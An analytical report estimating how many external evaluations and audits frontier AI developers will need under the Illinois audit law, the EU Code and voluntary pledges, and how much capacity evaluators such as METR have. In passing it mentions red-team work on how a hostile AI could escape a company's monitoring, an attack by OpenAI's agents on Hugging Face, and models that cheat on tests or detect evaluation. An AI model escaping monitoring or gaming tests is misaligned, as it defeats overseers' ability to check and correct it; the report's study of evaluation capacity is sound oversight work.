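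Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports. Most duties in that section closely resemble those in California's SB 53. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority. Skadden describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor could leave it out.

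The auditor doesn't have to test any models or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so the duty creates no new external evaluations.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer would qualify, as it is under the EU's Code. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm might qualify by bringing in specialists.

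Auditors can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or make them read the material on its premises. Their report must describe their methods, list the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and explain any material breaches. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The public should therefore learn more about an Illinois audit than about an outside test under SB 53, which doesn't require the developer to name the evaluator.

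A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### How many audits a year

Each covered company needs one audit a year, so the earlier estimate of about five large frontier developers, or perhaps ten, gives 5 to 10 audits a year. The next table compares this with the number of external evaluations those companies would need if each new model had to be tested for four risks, as under the EU's Code of Practice.

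| Companies | New models per company | Audits a year | External evaluations a year, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 160 |

All the totals are calculated. A more productive developer may still need a longer audit, because it has more model reports to check.

Some evaluators already organise their work by company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the participating developers' most capable internal models and how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models.

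The number of companies could grow by 2028. If Mistral's training runs had grown as fast as the largest ones, it would have reached the US threshold about a year after its largest model on Epoch AI's list (calculated). More developers will probably pass the computation test by 2028, and the revenue test will then exclude more developers than the computation test does. A high case of 15 audits a year allows for several more large technology companies.

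Illinois should have a better count of large frontier developers before the first audits. From January 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which must publish a list of those that have filed.

The duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The duty to have a framework under Illinois law also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine. Because the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

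### How much work one audit takes

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI, so developers and auditors will largely decide how thorough an audit is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They also estimate what these levels would cost, but call the estimates highly uncertain.

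The next table converts their costs into staff time, assuming $1,000 per person-day. It also includes a hypothetical four-week document review by two people, as an example of the least that a developer might try to pass off as an audit.

| Depth of audit | Duration and access | Cost of one audit | Person-days (calculated) | Person-years for 5 to 10 audits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short document review | Four weeks; documents only | $40,000 (calculated) | 40 | 1–2 |
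| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; ordinary API access to several model versions, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000–600,000 | 300–600 | 7–27 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | 1,000 or more | 23–45 or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; all models, processes and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Several thousand a year | Not yet practical |
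| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Several thousand a year | Not yet practical |

These staff figures are probably too high, since part of the money pays for computing and secure equipment, and specialists may charge more than 1,000 dollars a day. At 2,000 dollars a day, an AAL-2 audit would take 500 person-days instead of 1,000. Even without that adjustment, five short document reviews would take 200 person-days, while ten AAL-2 audits would take 10,000, or 50 times as many (calculated). The developer's own staff must also find records and give interviews.

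An AAL-1 audit can find obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but Brundage and colleagues say it can't detect gaps between the documents and what staff actually do. This is a serious limitation in Illinois, where the main question is whether a company follows its own framework. Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release. A document review may find a signed approval form for each model. An AAL-2 auditor would also examine how the committee reached its decisions and interview the people involved, and might discover that the committee signed one form after the release.

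Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-2 would suit the Illinois duty well, but nothing in the Act clearly requires it. The Act also lacks some of the independence rules that Brundage and colleagues attach to AAL-2, such as a cooling-off period for people who move between auditor and developer. An audit that the developer pays for couldn't reach AAL-3, because that level requires funding from someone else.

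### California's rules for assessors and a possible federal override

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 organise the supply of assessors without creating demand for them, but they could make it easier to comply with the Illinois Act. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and recognition as a verification organisation under SB 813 would help show it. Being listed on AB 1405's registry of AI auditors might not be enough to show competence, since a listed auditor could be good at checking recruitment software but know little about frontier models.

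Federal law could replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets the state agency accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal document requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. If passed, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have to meet that condition to qualify. Congress could also override state laws directly, as the White House recommended in March 2026. The number of required audits would then fall back to zero unless the federal law included its own audit duty.

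### The White House accord

President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in late September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article.

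With one partner each, the six companies would have six partnerships. The word "or" in the quoted wording lets a company choose between an audit of its practices and a test of its models, so neither the audit total nor the model-test total can include all six. The wording also doesn't specify how often the partner must do either.

The state laws would make the promise enforceable only if a company wrote it into its published safety framework.

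### The pledges to embed evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI developer with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead work on testing models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that would be at least 400 million dollars a year (calculated), more than a hundred times the yearly value of the AI Office's testing contracts. However,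 this is only expected spending, and it doesn't commit either company to a number of evaluations.

The two developers have announced these other assessors since October.

| Developer | Assessor | Staff, where announced | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | 6 | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | – | Narrow reviews |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | 6, for four months | Whether models try to undermine their training or controls |
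| OpenAI | METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), and a planned test of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | –, for six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | – | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

METR's team at Anthropic has the strongest terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and legally privileged information, and METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive. UA.News reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs permission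 to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they evaluate. The company's arrangement with Accenture is more open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, even if its staff are competent.

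OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company tied the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Its agreements with the assessors therefore shouldn't be counted under both the accord and Altman's pledge.

The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had mentioned in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the unedited written reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can decline requests for further access. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot and will publicly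 report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. In the same article, OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI has different terms for each assessor and the final say on much of what they investigate.

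Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Given what Transluce says about its own access, the critics are right that the pilot falls short of the commitment, but it still gives outsiders much more access than ordinary customers get.

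### How much staff time the embedded teams use

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months. That is about 440 person-days, which is in the range for one AAL-1 audit. METR's six people would provide 1,320 person-days if they stayed at Anthropic full-time for a year. The combined 1,760 person-days would be enough for 22 external evaluations at the 80 person-days each assumed earlier (all totals calculated).

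Most of this work would meet only a small part of the demand under the EU's Code. OpenAI's four assessors focus on whether its models and safeguards behave as intended, which is closest to the loss-of-control risk in the Code. OpenAI would still need outside tests for the Code's other three risks.

The strict confidentiality rules also make staff harder to share. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. If another developer urgently needed a test, METR couldn't reassign those six people without dealing with the confidential information they had learned.

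### OpenAI's dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, a repost by Formosa Deportiva said that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors.

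Both accounts could be true. An employee who gives an evaluator confidential material might break a company rule while trying to raise a safety concern. Judging whether OpenAI treated the employees fairly would require seeing the messages and the rules.

The dispute could affect the quality of assessments whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. Under the terms OpenAI announced in November, Apollo's team must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to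 share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does. But the Act's main protection covers disclosures to state and federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and doesn't mention outside evaluators or auditors. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act protects good-faith disclosures of violations, which might help an employee who told an auditor about a breach. An employee who only discussed a model's worrying behaviour with an evaluator would have a weaker case.

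### Required audits and promised assessments

| Source | Legal force | Number | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Law | None in 2027; 5 to 10 a year from 2028 | External audits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but no duty to hire anyone | 0 | Rules for assessors |
| White House accord | Promise | 6, with one partner per company | An auditor or an evaluator |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | Promise | 7 announced by late November 2026 | Embedded teams and narrower reviews |

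The two rows of promises overlap because Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the accord. Their seven agreements, plus one partner for each of the other four signatories, would make 11 working relationships (calculated). Each could produce several evaluations in a year or none.

From 2028, some of these assessors could also carry out the Illinois audits. A team that already has access to a developer's records and staff could check compliance with much less work than a new team, if the developer hired it to do so and it met the rule on financial interests. The 5 to 10 required audits might then need few additional organisations. A developer that preferred a cheaper document review could still hire someone else.

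## How many evaluators there are and how much they test

A handful of small specialist organisations and two government bodies do most of the external evaluation of frontier models. CNBC (2026) describes a field of mostly small organisations and a few larger accounting and auditing firms, such as Accenture. Headcounts alone don't show how much evaluators can test, because one assessment may take a team a week and another three months.

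### Who tests for which risks

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of developers' models. It named nine organisations that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and two that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next table combines that comparison with more recent work.

| Organisation | Main subjects tested | Documented work, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control, including AI that automates AI research | Nine assessments with companies in the year to November 2026 |
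| Apollo Research | Deception and covert sabotage | GPT-5; Claude Sonnet 4.5; six people at OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | Model behaviour and the quality of alignment tests | Six-week pilot at OpenAI from December 2026 |
| SecureBio | Biological harm | GPT-5; reviews for Anthropic; contracts with the US and EU authorities |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Cyber offence | GPT-5 |
| FAR.AI | Safeguards, especially against biological misuse | GPT-5; leads an AI Office contract |
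| Gray Swan | Ways round safeguards | GPT-5 |
| EquiStamp | Cyber offence | Cyber benchmarks; subcontractor to the AI Office |
| Vals AI | Performance on tasks from particular industries | Benchmarks |
| **Public bodies** | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber offence, biological and chemical harm, loss of control | GPT-5; Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Cyber offence, biological and chemical harm | GPT-5 |

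No organisation in the table specialises in harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the EU's Code of Practice singles out. FAR.AI is a subcontractor on the AI Office's contract for that risk, but its work on GPT-5 concerned biological and system-level jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A developer that needed an outside manipulation test would probably have to hire a university group or a team that mainly works on something else.

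Vals AI shouldn't count towards capacity for dangerous-capability testing, because it measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries. That work is useful to business customers but requires different staff from dangerous-capability testing. Vals AI could move into safety testing and has the money to do so.

The public bodies also share people and money with the private organisations. METR says it receives funding from the UK institute and a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. SecureBio works for CAISI as well as for developers. Adding public and private capacity together could therefore count some working days twice.

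### Staff and funding

METR's growth is the best documented. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person non-profit in April 2026. A few months later it had about 35, according to Business Standard, citing a Business Insider interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. It therefore grew about 26% a year over just under two and a half years (calculated).

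Only some of these people run evaluations. On 24 November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. The technical staff also build tests, maintain software and do research. One project can occupy many of them at once. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November review of publicly available models, had eleven contributors. Eight of them are on METR's list of technical staff, about a third of that list (calculated), though some may have contributed only a few days.

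METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

The other specialists' capacity has to be estimated. If each of the seven besides METR and Vals AI has 10 to 25 people who run evaluations, with the upper limit set by METR's technical staff of 25, then the seven and METR together have 95 to 200 (calculated). This total relies on an assumed range rather than a staff count, and it leaves out the government bodies and the consultancies that have recently entered the field.

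### METR's output in a year

METR's *Featured Research*, a dated list of its assessments, includes seven that METR carried out with companies between March and September 2026. METR published two more in November.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Document review |
| 26 March | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Test of safeguards |
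| 8 May | The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report | Document review |
| 19 May | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Tests and company assessment |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model test |
| 26 August | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | Incident investigation |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Model test |
| 5 November | AI-driven acceleration of research at Anthropic | Company study |
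| 5 November | The section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report | Document review |

Only two of the nine are tests of a single named model. The May assessment adds four evaluations if each company's internal models count once for loss of control. The March test of Anthropic's monitoring fed into that assessment, so counting it separately would double-count some of the work. That makes about six external evaluations in the strict sense, all for loss of control. The review by Kinniment and colleagues would add one for each public model they tested.

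The document reviews can still involve substantial work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which updates its May review, drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR tested more individual models when it had fewer staff. It lists six evaluations done with companies in 2025, covering eight models, and three evaluations of Chinese models done without company involvement. It had listed only two evaluations for 2026 by late October. The list understates the total because it has no separate entries for the models on METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete.

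The change seems deliberate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. This makes sense because those risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally. But it means an evaluator can double its staff without doing more of the per-release tests the Code calls for. A forecast that assumes METR's new hires will all add to model testing would be too optimistic.

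### Outside tests of five leading models

Developers' system cards and survey answers give a broader view of how much evaluators test. The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers one model from each of the five main US developers. The table converts its findings to the unit used in the counting formula.

| Model | Outside testers | External evaluations (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine named | 10 |
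| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Two named | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Not named; four subject areas | 4, with one organisation per area |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not named | At least 1 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | None mentioned | 0 |

Of the ten evaluations of GPT-5, five covered biological or chemical harm, three covered cyber offence and two covered loss of control. The UK institute and CAISI each count twice because each tested for two kinds of risk. The count excludes Microsoft's red team, which looked at psychosocial harms, among others, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. None of the eight organisations counted tested for manipulation, so GPT-5 lacked one of the four outside evaluations that make up the Code's minimum, despite having ten in total.

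Both evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concerned misalignment, so they would cover only one of the Code's four risks. Anthropic would need outside tests for the other three, unless it could rely on an exemption or on tests it didn't publish.

The five models had 17 external evaluations in total, or 3.4 each. At that rate, the central estimate of fifteen models near the frontier a year would mean 51 evaluations a year. But GPT-5 had 10 of the 17, and the other four models averaged 1.75, a rate that would mean only 26 a year. If each of the five developers had only one model tested by outsiders in a year, the total for that year would be 17 (all figures calculated).

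METR's output provides a rough cross-check. It completed six evaluations with 25 technical staff, or about one for every four people. At that rate, the assumed 95 to 200 evaluators would complete 23 to 48 a year (calculated). This estimate excludes government bodies, which carried out 5 of the 12 evaluations by named testers in the table. A reasonable estimate is that the field completed about 20 to 50 external evaluations a year in 2025 and 2026. The lower half of that range seems more likely because GPT-5 had unusually broad testing.

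Developers have used more outside assessors since late 2025. Meta, for example, had no outside testing mentioned for Llama 4 but took part in METR's company assessment a few months later. A count from the 2026 system cards could therefore be higher. It would still miss several kinds of work:

- tests that the developer or a government keeps confidential
- assessments of models that a company uses only internally
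- repeat rounds on successive versions of the same model
- tests of released models that outsiders run without the developer's help.

Developers also control how their system cards describe outside tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had the final say over which parts of evaluators' reports went into its system cards, while Anthropic wrote its own summary of the evaluators' main findings.

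Counts based on system cards could miss a lot of repeat testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that designs standards for audits, describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a model is released. If an evaluator retests a model after the developer changes its safeguards, the system card will probably list one evaluator and one result. The team has done nearly twice the work, but counting it as one evaluation is right for comparison with the number the law could require.

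### Staff time for each assessment

Three of METR's 2026 projects show how much staff time a detailed assessment takes.

| Project | Staff | Duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Two lead researchers and other staff; one tester inside Anthropic for three weeks | 13 weeks from the start of the assessment window to publication | 325–650, if five to ten people worked throughout |
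| Hugging Face investigation | Two employees and a contractor | About six weeks at most | Under 100 |
| Study of acceleration at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff | 11 weeks | About 140 |

METR says its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. The progress report lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks among the evidence on capabilities alone. If five to ten people had worked on the project full-time (our assumption), it would have taken about 80 to 160 person-days per company (our calculation).

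The tester inside Anthropic was David Rein, a METR researcher. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says he spent three weeks trying to work out how a hostile AI could escape the company's monitoring. That is about 15 person-days for one line of testing at one company. METR planned a second round for later in the year.

The Hugging Face investigation had a much smaller team. CNBC reports that OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor, and that METR took no payment. The attack happened in mid-July and METR published its findings on 26 August. Three people working full-time on every business day in between would have spent 96 person-days (calculated). Another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated alongside METR, so the total outside effort was larger. Investigations like this are hard to plan for because nobody can predict how many incidents there will be in a year.

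The best staffing figure comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that the same engagement also produced the November review of Anthropic's August risk report, for which METR read a private version of the report. The two assessments together therefore took about 140 person-days.

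The full lead time was also longer than eleven weeks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had begun the process with METR earlier in the year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Agreeing on access takes time even when both sides want the project to succeed. After the research, they also have to agree on what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

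Detailed assessments also take up the developer's staff time. METR, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, says two Anthropic researchers met with it often and spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. METR believes they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. A company can't easily provide such people to four evaluators at once, so the number of detailed assessments may depend partly on how much time its experts can spare.

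The earlier estimates assumed 80 person-days per evaluation, or four people working for the 20 business days the Code suggests. METR's projects suggest that this is reasonable for a focused model test but too low for a study with extensive internal access. Four people with only one week of access before release would spend 20 person-days on the model.

### Time and access before release

Evaluators have often had only a week to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute reports longer periods for other developers.

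| Model | Longest outside access before release |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 | Two to three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks |
| Grok 4 | More than five weeks |

For GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, these are the longest periods any evaluator had, so other evaluators of those models may have had much less. In none of the 12 evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by named evaluators did the evaluator have 20 business days of continuous access before release. The unnamed evaluators of Gemini and Grok could have had that long, but xAI reported its own figure in a survey, and outsiders can't ask an unnamed evaluator to confirm it.

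Testing time had not clearly improved by the summer of 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Axios reported these problems at several organisations but didn't say how many testers had them.

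When evaluators share limited access to a model, hiring more staff may not speed up testing. Suppose an access point handles 4,000 test runs a day and four organisations share it equally. An organisation that needs 10,000 runs would wait ten days, however many people it hired, compared with two and a half days if it had sole access. Only the developer can raise the limit, so when a developer complains that evaluators are slow, its own limit may be the cause.

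Short access periods also limit the kinds of test an evaluator can run. Charnock and colleagues say that with one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing prompts and public benchmarks, but usually have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. Longer access lets them write tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to get statistically reliable results. But the developer may then have to delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

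The depth of access matters as well. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to three standards in the Code.

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Query the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built it | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities of words, and retrain the model on their own data | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
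| AL3, "more innovative" | Examine and change the model's internal workings, with comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or decisions that depend on the results |

For the flagship models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the deepest access that the Future of Life Institute lists was to versions without some or all of the usual safeguards. This helps evaluators because a refusal can hide what the model could otherwise answer. But Charnock and colleagues class it as "black-box" access, which they consider suitable for a minor update, because evaluators still see only the model's outputs.

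Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to different answers can save time, because they need fewer repeated runs to estimate how often it will give a dangerous answer. But Charnock and colleagues also say that evaluators usually need more time to use additional access, and that long documents don't help much if a team has only a few days to read them.

The estimate of 20 to 50 evaluations a year overstates how many could be done under the Code, because much of the past work was done in less time than the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues assume that a longer evaluation keeps the same number of staff, and so takes more expert hours. If the average evaluation took two weeks and developers extended it to four, the same people could complete only about half as many, or 10 to 25 a year (calculated). The real reduction would be smaller, since evaluators also spend time preparing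 tests and writing reports, and a longer evaluation period doesn't necessarily add to that.

Models are becoming harder to evaluate. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and can tell when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators must therefore check whether a good score reflects real ability and whether good behaviour would continue outside the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results vary more when evaluators test systems of several AI agents instead of a single model. That variation requires more runs, so each evaluation could take longer even if developers' rules and deadlines stayed the same.

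### Whether talent or money limits growth

Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not money. Its job advertisements offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard, yet it was struggling to hire enough researchers. She would ideally like the team to be many times larger, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an account of the interview by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

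The figures support her. If each employee costs an assumed 500,000 dollars a year, 71 million dollars would pay for 142 person-years, or 35 employees for about four years (calculated). Donors may have spread their commitments over several years, and METR has other costs, but it could clearly afford a much larger team.

This is a recent change, as METR could fairly have said in 2025 that it needed money. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about 5 million dollars for each of three main areas of work in 2026. The commitments announced in August 2026 were nearly five times the combined 15 million (calculated).

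METR's June 2026 progress report for donors is more positive about recruitment. It credits "strong interest from candidates" for several good hires, including researchers from leading PhD programmes. Both accounts could be true, since an organisation can attract many applicants and still find few who meet its standard. Each also suits its audience, because donors want to hear that donations produce results, and a public appeal for talent may attract applicants.

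METR's capacity also grew by less than its headcount suggests. The June report says that METR moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, who were already doing useful work, into full-time jobs. Similarly, when one evaluator hires from another, the field as a whole gains less capacity than the hiring evaluator does.

The best evidence against a general shortage of evaluators is that Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in a year. METR, by contrast, added perhaps five people between April and the summer. Vals AI probably recruits from a larger pool, because someone who can write a good test of legal or financial work may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Its growth shows that an evaluation company can expand quickly when its work requires more common skills, which is a reason to expect routine benchmark testing and company audits to grow faster than tests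 for loss of control or biological weapons.

People outside METR describe the same shortage. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system of independent auditors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of those skills, told her that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about a company's internal governance. A Massachusetts bill would require many such people, since it calls for an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. For five companies, that would be 5 audits and 15 rounds of evaluation a year (calculated).

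Training more evaluators may take longer than lawmakers expect, according to Irwin. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a federal bill with a transition period in which the government would do some of the evaluation work itself. That could help if the government trained new people, but hiring people from METR or Apollo Research would mostly move the shortage to those organizations.

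Money is still a problem for other evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question is who will pay these organisations and whether an evaluator will lose business after an unfavourable report. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from AI companies, but it relies on those companies for free use of their models. An evaluator without donors or free use of models would have to charge developers, borrow, or run smaller tests.

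Some tests are expensive before staff start work. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. He said EquiStamp would have to buy information about vulnerabilities at 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each to do this responsibly, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 vulnerabilities would cost 1 to 2 million dollars (calculated). One vulnerability could cost as much as the staff time for an 80-person-day evaluation at 1,000 dollars a day.

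METR's statement is therefore convincing for METR in 2026, but it doesn't describe every evaluator. A well-funded organisation that tests for loss of control needs more experts, while a small cyber firm may have the experts but lack the money for a realistic test. However much staff or money they have, both can't start testing until the developer gives them access to the model. Developers do this voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as Chan told Axios.

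## Demand and capacity compared

Evaluators completed an estimated 20 to 50 external evaluations a year in 2025 and 2026, and the central estimate of demand under the EU's Code of Practice is 60. A fuller comparison has to include the Commission's evaluations and the Illinois audits, count shared work only once, and account for how long each evaluation takes.

### One total for all the rules

| Source | Low | Central | High |
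|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 20 | 60 | 240 |
| Promises enforceable in California and New York | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Overlap with the Code | 0 | −15 | −45 |
| Evaluations ordered by the Commission | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **External evaluations (calculated)** | **20** | **65** | **250** |
| **Illinois audits, from 2028** | **5** | **8** | **15** |

The state promises add no evaluations to the total because the Code figures already assume that every developer near the frontier has each model tested for all four risks, and one test can serve all three rules. Counting California and New York separately would give 95 evaluations in the central case, which is 30 too many (calculated).

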